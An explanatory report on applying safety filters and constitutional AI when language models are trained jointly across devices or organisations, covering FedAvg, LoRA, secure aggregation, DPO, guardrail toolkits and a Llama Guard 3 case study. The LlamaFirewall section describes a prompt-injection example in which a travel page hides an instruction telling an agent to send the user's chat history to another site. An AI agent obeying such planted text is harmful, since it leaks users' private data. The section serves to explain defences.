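# Safety filters and constitutional AI in federated and cross-organisation model training

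## What are safety filters, constitutional AI and federated training?

A large language model learns from text to predict the next word. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on example conversations until it works as an assistant. A model that learns from abusive or dangerous answers will tend to give such answers itself. Two well-known methods address this. A safety filter is a classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revisions.

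Both methods come from a setting in which one company holds all the training data and can inspect it. In federated training, several participants, such as phones, hospitals or banks, instead keep their own data and train one model together by exchanging changes to it. The usual reason is privacy. For language models, another reason is the limited supply of public text. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *OpenFedLLM* that good public text was running out while a great deal of private text, in fields such as medicine and finance, went unused because its owners could not share it.

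The same privacy hides harmful data from anyone who might remove it. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, point out that conversations with real users are uncurated and may contain hate speech or harassment. If participants train on such material, the server (the party that coordinates training) merges what their models learned from it and sends the result back to all participants.

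### Safety filters and constitutional AI

Developers use safety filters on training data and in running systems. On training data, the filter checks each example, usually a question with an answer, and the developer removes those it labels unsafe before training. In a running system, the filter checks what the user types and what the model writes, and the surrounding software blocks whatever fails the check. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a language model used as a filter in running systems. Noh and Baek later used a successor of it on training data, so one classifier can be used for both.

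A filter on a running system leaves the model unchanged. The model can still write harmful answers, and the protection lasts only as long as whoever runs the model keeps the filter on. This protection is weaker in federated training, because every participant receives a copy of the model. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, but someone has to be able to run the filter on those data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *FedDetox* that a single company gathers the raw data and cleans them centrally before training, whereas in federated training each participant has to clean the data on their own machine, which may be a phone with little memory.

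Constitutional AI comes from the company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label thousands of outputs as harmful. The only human guidance on harm was about ten principles in plain language and a handful of examples, which the model used to judge and rewrite its own answers. Unlike a filter, which removes bad examples, this method supplies good ones. The researchers also wanted the assistant to engage with harmful requests and explain why it declined them, because an earlier assistant of theirs, trained on human ratings, often dodged controversial questions.

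### One round of federated fine-tuning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of uses on phones, such as a keyboard that learns to predict the next word from what people type.

Today's language models are much larger than those keyboard models. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be billions of them. Sending them all back and forth in every round would cost too much, so participants usually train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The method is from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

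$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number such as 4. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues mention for the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while an adapter with $r = 4$ holds 98,304, less than a thousandth as many. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for a fine-tuned version of the whole model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

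One round of federated fine-tuning, as Noh and Baek lay it out, then goes like this:

1. The server sends participants the frozen model, which they need only once, and the current shared adapter.
2. Each participant trains the adapter on its own data.
3. Each participant sends its trained adapter back. The data stay put.
4. The server combines the adapters into a new shared adapter, and the next round begins.

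Step 4 is aggregation. The usual rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues write as

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the weights that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of its training examples, and $n$ is the total across all participants in the round. A participant with twice as much data as another counts twice as much in the average. If all participants hold the same amount, the rule is a plain mean.

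Suppose five participants hold equal amounts of data and one adapter weight starts at 0. One participant's training moves it to 1.0 and the other four leave it alone. The server computes $(1.0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5$, so the shared weight moves to 0.2. Averaging dilutes each participant's changes, whether useful or harmful, but does not erase them, and the next round starts from 0.2. If the same participant raised the weight by 1.0 in each of five rounds and the others left it alone, the shared weight would reach 1.0. In practice the others may well pull it back, since they are training too. Dilution also depends on how much data each participant holds, because the average is weighted by number of examples. A participant with half of all the examples would have moved the weight by 0.5 in a single round.

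Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights and then trained on different data, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server sends every participant the same starting weights each round.

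Averaging the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, as Zhu and colleagues do, does not give the average of the products $BA$. Suppose one entry of $A$ starts at 1 and one entry of $B$ at 0, and one participant in five moves them to 2 and 1. That participant's product is 2 and everyone else's is 0, so the mean product is 0.4. The averaged entries are 1.2 and 0.2, whose product is 0.24. The 0.2 in the earlier example is therefore exact for a single adapter weight but only approximate for the model's behaviour.

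### Phones, organisations and divided models

"Federated" training covers situations that have little in common beyond the averaging. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates training across devices (cross-device) from training across organisations (cross-silo).

Federated training across devices can in principle involve up to ten billion of them. A typical application uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. The server cannot address a particular device, each device will probably take part only once, and 5 per cent or more of those in a round drop out because the battery runs low or the connection fails. Google and Apple already had such systems in consumer products in 2019, mainly for keyboards and voice recognition.

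Avent and colleagues put the number of participating organisations at 2 to 100, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) likewise puts the usual number within a hundred. The organisations are known by name, are nearly always available, and can take part in every round. *FedP3E* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious software, gives hospitals, banks and research institutions as examples and notes that such participants have strategic interests of their own. They may even be competitors, which raises the question of why a bank should improve a model that its rivals will also receive. The difference matters for safety because a hospital, unlike an anonymous phone, can sign a contract and answer questions about its data.

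Peer-to-peer training is a form of joint training without a central server. Each participant holds the whole model and averages its copy with those of a few neighbours, so the copies gradually converge. Because there is no server and no single shared model during training, a safety method that relies on the server to repair the merged model after each round cannot be used.

Split learning also divides the model itself. A neural network processes its input in layers. The participant runs the first few, up to a "cut layer", and sends the output to another party, which runs the rest. During training, that party sends corrections back to the participant. Neither party has to share its raw data, and neither holds the complete model during training. The participant could still filter its training data, but constitutional AI needs a model that can write whole answers and then criticise them, so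 the parties would have to cooperate even to generate those answers.

### What differs between participants and what the server sees

Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed (IID) when every sample comes from the same source in the same way. Data in federated training are seldom like this, and are described as "non-IID" or "non-identical". McMahan and colleagues treated this as part of the problem from the start, since each phone holds what its own user types and no single phone is representative of the population.

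Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways in which participants' data can differ. Participants may hold very different amounts of data, or different mixtures, as when one sees mostly medical questions and another mostly complaints about bank charges. They may also label the same thing differently because their preferences differ, which is perhaps the difficult case for safety. If one organisation marks an answer as acceptable and another marks it as harmful, no single shared model can satisfy both, and averaging will produce a compromise that neither chose.

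Non-identical data also make training harder, because the participants' updates move the shared weights in different directions. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) reports that accuracy suffers and that none of the algorithms it compares is best in every case. SCAFFOLD, an alternative to FedAvg that recurs in safety experiments, corrects each participant's training steps so that they drift less from the common direction. Ye and colleagues tested seven algorithms on language models and also found that none was best overall, although all seven did better than participants training alone.

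A model update can reveal the data it was trained on, even when the data stay with their owner. In a simple word-prediction model, some weights change only if a particular word occurred in the user's messages, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the messages contained. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) observed that the server needs only the sum of the updates. They proposed secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only this sum.

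Each pair of participants privately agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example with five participants, suppose the one with the update of 1.0 and one with an update of 0 agree on 7.3. The first sends 8.3 and the second sends −7.3. The server can't learn either update from these messages, but when it adds up all the messages the masks cancel, and it gets the correct total of 1.0 and the correct average of 0.2. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, which makes a masked value look completely random. Further steps let the remaining participants remove the masks of those who drop out, as long as no more than a third of the participants do. The protocol adds a moderate amount of communication. With about a thousand participants and a million weights each, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that a participant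 transmits 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

The shared weight moved by 0.2, but the server cannot determine whether one participant submitted a change of 1.0 or all five submitted changes of 0.2. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to protect against a prying server and assumed that the participants behave honestly. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) credits a later version with withstanding an attacker who controls up to a third of the devices, but that version protects the secrecy of the honest updates and does not check whether an update is good for the model.

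### Training on preferred answers

Many of the safety experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. If the prompt asks how to build a bomb, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected answer a set of instructions. Training makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

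The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people like, and then they train the language model to earn high rewards. DPO gets rid of the reward model by a piece of algebra, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Suppose training should raise the reward $r(x,y)$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ without moving the model too far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model $\pi^*$ is then known in advance:

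$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out when one compares them, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

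$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,q(y_w) - q(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad q(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity $q(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The formula gives the loss for one example, and training lowers the average loss over all examples. At the start the two models are identical, so $q$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

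Ye and colleagues chose DPO for federated training for practical reasons. Two-stage training is tedious when each stage takes many rounds of communication, and reinforcement learning is unstable, which is a bigger problem when a failed run has to be restarted with all the participants. In their version, each participant trains the adapter by DPO on its own pairs of answers, then sends it in for averaging as usual. Each participant therefore also decides which answer in a pair is preferred.

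### How researchers measure safety

Most experiments give the trained model harmful prompts and count how many get harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that get a harmful answer, and the safety rate is the share that get a harmless one. If a model gives harmful answers to 52 of 520 prompts, its attack success rate is 10 per cent and its safety rate is 90 per cent. The two rates add up to 100 per cent only if the same rule decides what counts as harmful, so one paper's safety rate may not be comparable with another's attack success rate.

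The prompts often come from AdvBench, a collection of 520 requests for harmful content. Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate on it, while Noh and Baek report a safety rate. Noh and Baek score the answers by checking for set phrases. This check takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but the presence of a phrase doesn't show whether an answer would help someone do harm.

HHH stands for "helpful, honest, and harmless", the three qualities that define a well-behaved assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The model sees a conversation with two possible replies and has to pick the better one. The version that Noh and Baek use has 438 such questions. That matches the total in Bai and colleagues, who added 217 harder questions to 221 from the work of Askell and colleagues after models began to get well over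 90 per cent of the earlier ones right. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so a score of 55 or 60 is only slightly better than chance. Some of the newer questions also count an evasive reply as the worse choice when the other reply is harmless and helpful. HHH tests whether a model can choose between two given replies, so a model could do well on it and still write harmful answers of its own.

A model that refused every request would have a perfect safety rate but be useless, so researchers also report helpfulness. They commonly use MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in eight fields, including writing, mathematics and coding. Another language model, GPT-4 in Noh and Baek's case, scores each answer from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models used as judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about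 as often as human experts agreed with one another.

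## What do industry toolkits assume about who trains the model?

Meta, Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all publish tools for making AI applications safer, and organisations that wanted to protect a jointly trained model would probably start with these. Most of the tools check the prompts and answers of a model already in use. Their instructions are written for a single developer who decides what counts as harmful, reads the training data and runs the finished application. In joint training, different parties may do these jobs, or nobody may do them.

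### What the toolkits contain

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are language models that serve as safety filters. They differ mainly in where the definition of harm comes from. Meta made Llama Guard 3 to work with a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The ShieldGemma filters detect a set of key harms, and Google publishes their weights so that developers can train them further for their own purposes.

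IBM's Granite Guardian has built-in criteria such as violence, profanity and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training). It also checks for evasiveness, which Bai and colleagues wanted to remove from their assistant. Users can write their own criteria in plain language. In one of IBM's examples, the criterion is that a message contains personal information, and the filter flags a user's message that includes a social security number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard depends even more on the developer, because it takes the developer's written policy as input along with the text it judges.

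NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA, is software that sits between an application and its language model and determines when to call a filter. It can run checks at five points: when the user's message arrives, while the model is being steered through a dialogue, when the application retrieves documents, when the model uses a tool, and when an answer is ready. A check on the user's message can reject it or mask personal details in it. The developer chooses the checks in a configuration file.

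*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's protection for agents, which are language models that browse the web, write code or take other actions. For example, an agent planning a holiday might open a travel page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another website. A small classifier, PromptGuard 2, scans the page for phrases typical of jailbreaks and drops the page if it finds any. If the classifier misses the instruction, a larger language model that monitors the agent's reasoning can halt the agent when its goal shifts away from planning the trip. A third component scans code for security faults.

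These components deal with attacks on agents and with faulty code. PromptGuard 2 detects only explicit jailbreaking techniques, so it would probably let through both a plain question about making a bomb and the answer. A participant who wanted to remove harmful content from training data would need a content filter such as Llama Guard instead.

Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* covers more of the model lifecycle, with four parts on writing a policy, aligning the model with it, evaluating the result and adding safeguards. The safeguards include a tool for watermarking generated text, a method for training a filter on the developer's own policy with relatively little data, and ShieldGemma.

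Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox instead helps developers find out where a model makes mistakes and why. Microsoft says its tools include ones for exploring data, assessing fairness and analysing errors. The package's description on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, gives the example of a person who was refused a loan but would have got it with an income $10,000 higher. The description mentions a tool that measures gender bias in collections of text, but no filter for harmful prompts or answers.

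| Toolkit | What it acts on | What it must see | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Inputs and outputs | Text of prompts and responses | Developer of the application |
| LlamaFirewall | Inputs, the agent's reasoning, generated code | All of these while the agent works | Developer of the agent |
| NeMo Guardrails | Inputs, dialogue, retrieved text, tool use, outputs | All traffic between application and model | Developer of the application |
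| Google's toolkit | Training data and weights; also inputs and outputs | Training examples; text of prompts and responses | Developer who tunes and deploys the model |
| Granite Guardian | Inputs, outputs, retrieved text, tool calls | The text and a criterion | Developer of the application |
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Data and predictions, mainly to analyse them | Dataset, model and predictions | Developer of the model |
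| gpt-oss-safeguard | Inputs and outputs | The text and a written policy | Developer of the application |

Most of the toolkits appear to be actively maintained. Gitpedia's *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails Library* dates version 0.22.0 to 22 May 2026, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* now go up to 0.24.1. IBM's filter is at version 4.1, which LLM Reference, a model catalogue, dates to 29 April 2026. Google updated its ShieldGemma page in January 2026, although the text filters on it are still based on Gemma 2, an older model. Microsoft's toolbox is the exception. In May 2026, DepScope, a package-tracking site, still dated its latest release to July 2024.

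### Using these tools on training data

Noh and Baek's use of Llama Guard showed that a filter for prompts and answers can also check training examples. NeMo Guardrails recently made this easier. NVIDIA says version 0.24.0 can run its input and output checks on existing messages without generating a new answer, so a hospital could pass stored conversations through the checks before training on them.

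The same release changed what happens when a check fails to run properly. Earlier versions could treat a check as successful if the software could not interpret the content filter's reply. In a running application, this error may let one bad answer through, but in federated training the bad example would affect the model that everyone receives. Participants with different versions of the software might also clean their data differently without knowing it.

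### One party reads the data and writes the policy

Google's advice on tuning models for safety contains the clearest statement of what developers should do with training data. Developers should spend time reviewing their examples, since quality often matters more than quantity. The examples must cover every content policy for every use of the product. Developers should also remove duplicates and any data they will later use to test the model, and give clear instructions to the people who label the data.

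A participant in federated training can do all of this for its own data, but some of the advice concerns the combined dataset. Five banks might each hold plenty of examples about fraud and none about self-harm. Each bank could find the gap in its own collection, but it would not know whether the others had filled it. Two banks might also hold the same examples, which would then count twice in the average. Finding these overlaps without revealing the data would require an additional protocol.

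Test questions in the training data are a more serious problem for anyone who measures safety. Suppose one participant's data include the 520 AdvBench prompts, each with a refusal. The shared model might then refuse those prompts but still answer similar ones, so its measured safety rate would be too high. A single developer could search the training data for the test prompts, but the server in federated training can't, because it doesn't hold the data. The server's operator could ask every participant to run the search, or test the model on new, unpublished prompts.

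Where a filter runs also matters. Google's toolkit includes a cloud-based text moderation service, but a participant who used it would have to send Google its private text, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the data local. A participant can avoid this by downloading the weights of ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian and running the filter on its own machines.

Even if every participant cleaned its data carefully, they might disagree about what to remove. Google lets developers decide what alignment means for their product, and warns that what is safe in one application may be unsafe in another. One of its training examples is a request for a program that calculates the lethal dose of an ingredient for a person weighing 140 pounds, and the preferred answer is a refusal. Refusing is sensible for a public chatbot, but a hospital's poison unit may need that information.

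A hospital and a bank that train a model together could both use Granite Guardian and still filter differently, because each can write its own criteria. The hospital may keep examples that the bank would delete. This flexibility is an advantage for a single company, but participants in joint training need to agree on the criteria, the version of the filter and what to do with borderline cases, as well as on the filter itself. IBM says that custom criteria need testing, so somebody has to test the agreed criteria on each participant's kind of data. IBM trained and tested the filter only on English, which makes it harder to use for a group that works in several languages.

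### Computing power for the filter

ShieldGemma's text filters have 2, 9 or 27 billion weights. At the common size of two bytes per weight, the weights alone need about 4, 18 or 54 gigabytes of memory. Granite Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion weights and would need about 16 gigabytes. Compression can reduce these figures considerably, but a phone would still need memory for the filter as well as for the model it is training.

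Much smaller classifiers exist. IBM offers one with 38 million weights, which would take up less than 0.1 gigabytes, but it recognises only hate, abuse and profanity. PromptGuard 2 comes with 86 million or 22 million weights, and Chennabasappa and colleagues note that it can run without a graphics processor. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version took 92.4 milliseconds to check a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The smaller version took 19.3 milliseconds but was less accurate. Both classifiers are small because they cover a narrow task, so a phone that could run only one of them would leave most kinds of harmful training data in place.

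In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that evaluations often ignore the overhead of running these safeguards. They propose measuring the added delay before an answer and the added memory use. Delay matters less for cleaning training data because nobody is waiting for a reply, so a phone could check its examples overnight while charging. Memory is still a hard limit, since a filter that doesn't fit in the phone's memory can't run.

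Hospitals and banks are better placed because many can rent or buy a machine that runs a filter with 8 billion weights. They need such a machine anyway if they are fine-tuning a language model of similar size. The cost is still higher than in ordinary training, where one company installs the filter once, because every participant has to install and maintain its own copy.

### Control of the finished model

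Wang and colleagues define a jailbreak as successful if the guardrail lets the prompt or answer through and the model produces something harmful despite its own safety training. A company that offers a model over the internet controls both the guardrail and the safety training, and its customers cannot switch off the guardrail.

Each participant in federated training holds a copy of the model, so even a group that agreed to use NeMo Guardrails would depend on every participant's configuration file. If a participant lists no checks in the file, the software forwards requests to the model unchecked. The only protection the group can put into every copy is what the model learned in training, and a participant could weaken that too by training its copy further.

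Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that constitutional AI sets broad limits during training but cannot stop an attacker from later hijacking an agent through a poisoned web page. If they are right, a jointly trained model that acts as an agent needs a guardrail wherever someone runs it, however well the participants cleaned their data. Meta likewise tells developers to add suitable safeguards to the systems they build. If twenty hospitals each run the model, they need twenty guardrail installations, and an attacker may find the weakest one.

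### Which assumptions each kind of joint training removes

The toolkits' instructions assume that one party can read the data, one party writes the policy, there is enough computing power for a large filter, and one party controls the finished model. How many of these assumptions hold depends on how the parties divide the work.

| Kind of joint training | One party can read all the data | One party writes the policy | Power for a large filter | One party controls the finished model |
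|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, one training site | Yes | Only by agreement | Yes | Yes, until it gives out the weights |
| Federated, across devices | No | Usually the company that runs the server | Not on most phones | Partly: the company writes the app, but the devices hold the weights |
| Federated, across organisations | No | Only by agreement | Usually | No, each has a copy |
| Peer-to-peer | No | Only by agreement | Depends on the participants | No, each has a copy |
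| Split learning | No | Only by agreement | Depends on the participants | No party holds the whole model |

Training across organisations removes three of the assumptions, but a contract can partly make up for this. The members can agree on one policy, name the filter and its version, and require a guardrail on every copy of the model. When training runs across phones, one company sets the policy, so there is less to negotiate. However, the company has to find a filter small enough to run on the phones, and it cannot ask their owners what the filter missed.

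Peer-to-peer training has no server to distribute the filter or test the model, so participants would have to agree on how to do both before they began. In split learning, either party can stop the model's use by withdrawing. The party with the first layers can check each prompt, and the party with the last layers can check each answer. Both would have to run these checks for the protection to resemble an ordinary guardrail.

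### Where a filter would fit into a federated platform

Organisations seldom write their own software for federated training. Most use platforms such as Flower and NVIDIA FLARE to run the training rounds. Both platforms support secure aggregation or encryption of the model updates, as well as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an observer cannot tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

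None of these methods makes harmful data less harmful to the model. The noise may make the model learn less precisely, but it does so for useful and harmful data alike.

In NVIDIA FLARE, a "filter" is a component that changes the messages between the server and the participants, for example by adding noise or leaving out some of the weights. It does not classify text as safe or unsafe. By the time it handles an update, the training that produced the update is over and the text is no longer there to classify.

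A safety filter has to run earlier, in the code each participant uses to prepare its data. Federated training allows this, so a participant could download Granite Guardian, check every example and train only on those that pass. The server could send every participant the same filter and criteria, but it would have to trust them to use both, since it cannot tell from an update whether the sender filtered its data.

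### A joint project that pooled its data

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers from many institutions, avoided several of these problems by pooling the data. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, trained on a public supercomputer in France. The members collected one body of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, so they could inspect and filter it before training. Fluent speakers helped set the filters for web pages in their own languages, which would have been hard for any one company to arrange.

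For the finished model, BigScience chose a licence that lets anyone download BLOOM's weights but forbids a list of harmful uses. BigScience can cite the licence when someone misuses the model, but it has no technical means of stopping them, because users run their copies on their own machines. It lacks this control even though it could read all the training data. Hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records would have even less control, since they would also have to rely on one another to clean the data.

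## Does a safety filter recognise harmful data outside the setting it was built for?

Participants who cannot pool their data can agree to run the same filter, but it may not recognise what is harmful in their particular data. To measure how serious this can be, Noh and Baek ran Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's filter with 8 billion weights, on 20,000 responses from SQuARe, a South Korean collection of sensitive questions and answers. Human labellers had judged 6,000 of the responses harmful and 14,000 acceptable.

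The unmodified filter had a recall of 0.5 per cent, so it caught about 30 of the 6,000 harmful responses. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful, was 90.6 per cent. These two figures are consistent with 29 correct flags out of 32. The filter's accuracy was 70.1 per cent, barely above the 70.0 per cent that a filter marking everything safe would have scored on the same data.

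Noh and Baek then fine-tuned the filter on 20,000 other SQuARe responses, half of them harmful. This took an hour on four data-centre graphics processors. Recall rose to 73.7 per cent and precision fell to 56.7 per cent, which gives roughly these numbers:

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 6,000 | 4,420 | 1,580 |
| Acceptable responses | 14,000 | 3,380 | 10,620 |
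| Harmful share | 30% | 57% | 13% |

The filter deletes 39 per cent of the data, and 13 per cent of what remains is harmful. Each of the 20 participants in the experiment held 1,000 examples, so the average participant would keep about 610, of which about 79 would be harmful. The counts are approximate, since they give an accuracy of 75.2 per cent, while Noh and Baek report 75.5 per cent.

A participant with cleaner data would lose more good examples for each harmful one caught. The fine-tuned filter flagged about 24 per cent of the acceptable responses. If a hospital held 10,000 examples and only 100 were harmful, a filter with the same error rates would catch 74 of them and delete about 2,390 good examples. Training on data that was half harmful may have made the filter flag too much. According to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's technical description of the filter, users can treat the probability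 behind each verdict as a score and set their own threshold. A higher threshold for flagging would save good examples but let more harmful ones through.

### Two definitions of harm

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) covers sensitive questions that well-meaning users might ask. A Korean language model wrote questions and answers from news headlines, and 258 crowd workers labelled them. The questions concern divisive issues, matters with a clear ethical norm, or the future. An acceptable response is harmless without being evasive, a standard the paper takes from Bai and colleagues' work on constitutional AI. A response can fail by taking one side on a divisive issue, going against the norm or making a prediction.

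Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories. Many cover responses that help with or endorse something dangerous, such as violent crime, weapons of mass destruction or self-harm. Others cover content such as defamation, private information and erotica. The table lists questions from SQuARe, each with the category nearest to a response that would break SQuARe's rules.

| Question in SQuARe | Response that breaks its rules | Nearest Llama Guard 3 category | Does the category cover it? |
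|---|---|---|---|
| What is the religion we should all believe in? | Names one religion | Hate | Only if it demeans people of other faiths |
| Should you offer your seat to the elderly and the weak? | Says there is no need | Non-violent crimes | No, bad manners are not a crime |
| Should you invest in Samsung? | Says yes, the price will rise | Specialised advice | Probably, as financial advice |
| How long will the US–China conflict last? | Gives a date | None | No |

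The filter also misses some political content. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's page *LLaMA Guard 3* defines the elections category as covering only false information about how elections work. A response that tells people which party deserves their vote would break SQuARe's rules but pass the filter.

### Why the unmodified filter missed almost everything

This mismatch between the filter's categories and the labellers' rules may be enough to explain the low recall. Noh and Baek do not investigate the cause, so this is an inference, but several results fit it. Fine-tuning on SQuARe's labels raised recall from 0.5 to 73.7 per cent without changing the filter's size or design. Noh and Baek also used English versions of the responses, so the filter did not have to read Korean, although the translation may have lost some nuance.

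The news topics do not seem to have been the obstacle, because a classifier that had learned the right definition of harm also worked on new subjects. Lee and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier on their own labels, and it was 74.6 per cent accurate on the ordinary test set and 77.7 per cent accurate on 480 responses about topics they had kept out of training.

The mismatch does not fully explain the result, because investment advice falls under both definitions. If even one harmful response in twenty was plain investment advice, a filter that applied its own category reliably would have caught about 300 responses instead of 29. Llama Guard 3 may apply "specialised advice" more narrowly than its description suggests. The threshold may also have been too high for these data, since a filter can rank harmful responses above acceptable ones and still flag almost none of them. Noh and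 Baek report results at only one threshold.

The simplest check would be to have people relabel a few hundred of the responses using Meta's categories. If they found few violations, the filter worked as intended and the mismatch explains the result. If they found many, the filter is weak even at detecting the categories it was built for.

The fine-tuned filter's remaining errors probably come partly from inconsistent labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Lee and colleagues' labellers scored only 0.30 when judging whether a response was acceptable. Three people judged a response arguing that governments should spend more in a downturn, and one found it acceptable, one found it unacceptable and one could not decide. When people disagree this much, no filter can match the labels closely. Lee and colleagues' own classifier caught 79.7 per cent of harmful responses,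 not many more than the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 did.

SQuARe is also hard by design, because it selected for labelling the responses that an early classifier had most trouble classifying. That classifier scored 81.2 per cent on the first batch and 66.2 per cent on the harder second batch. Ordinary conversations would include many easier cases, so a fine-tuned filter might do better on them than on SQuARe.

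Noh and Baek describe their source as 31,000 harmful and 33,000 acceptable responses, while Lee and colleagues report 33,000 harmful and 31,000 acceptable for what appears to be the same dataset. A mistake in the description seems more likely than swapped labels, because swapped labels would mean that about nine in ten of the responses flagged by the unmodified filter were harmless.

A classifier with these error rates may be more useful for choosing among a model's answers than for cleaning training data, because choosing requires only a rough ranking, while cleaning requires a separate decision on every example. Lee and colleagues had the language model HyperCLOVA write eight answers to each question and kept the one their classifier rated most acceptable. The share of unacceptable answers fell from 45.1 to 20.8 per cent.

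Newer filters would not necessarily remove the mismatch. Llama Guard 4 has the same 14 categories as Llama Guard 3, according to NVIDIA's page *llama-guard-4-12b*. NVIDIA's own filter has 23 categories and supports nine languages, but not Korean, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, had the same difficulty when it mapped other datasets' labels to the standard list that Llama Guard 3 follows. Labels such as "Inquiry With Unsafe Opinion" had no counterpart, so it put them under "Others".

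### Unfamiliar prompts, languages and domains

A filter can also fail when the definition of harm stays the same but the text looks different. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts that placed harmful requests in a professional context. The paper describes the gap in accuracy between the two sets as consistent with "severe overfitting" to public tests, and suggests that some filters may have seen the public prompts in training. But the new prompts were also subtler, which may explain some of the gap.

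*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, then scored zero on 200 prompts it had not seen, catching none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* interprets this as a sign of memorisation. But protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input), and the second test contained harmful requests, so part of the drop may come from testing the detector on a different task.

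Overlap with training data can matter much less. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its filter's recall fell only from 80.6 to 78.4 per cent after a category of attacks that had leaked into the training data was removed from the test. The category made up about a tenth of the test. The paper also warns against trusting the filter's 99.9 per cent recall on Russian prompt injections, because some of that test was in the training data as well.

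Meta tried to avoid the problem with PromptGuard 2, its small jailbreak detector. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on a private dataset kept out of the training data. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the larger version caught 97.5 per cent of attacks and the smaller one 88.7 per cent, while the previous generation caught only 21.2 per cent. These are the company's own figures, but they show that detectors can work on unfamiliar attacks if the task is narrow enough.

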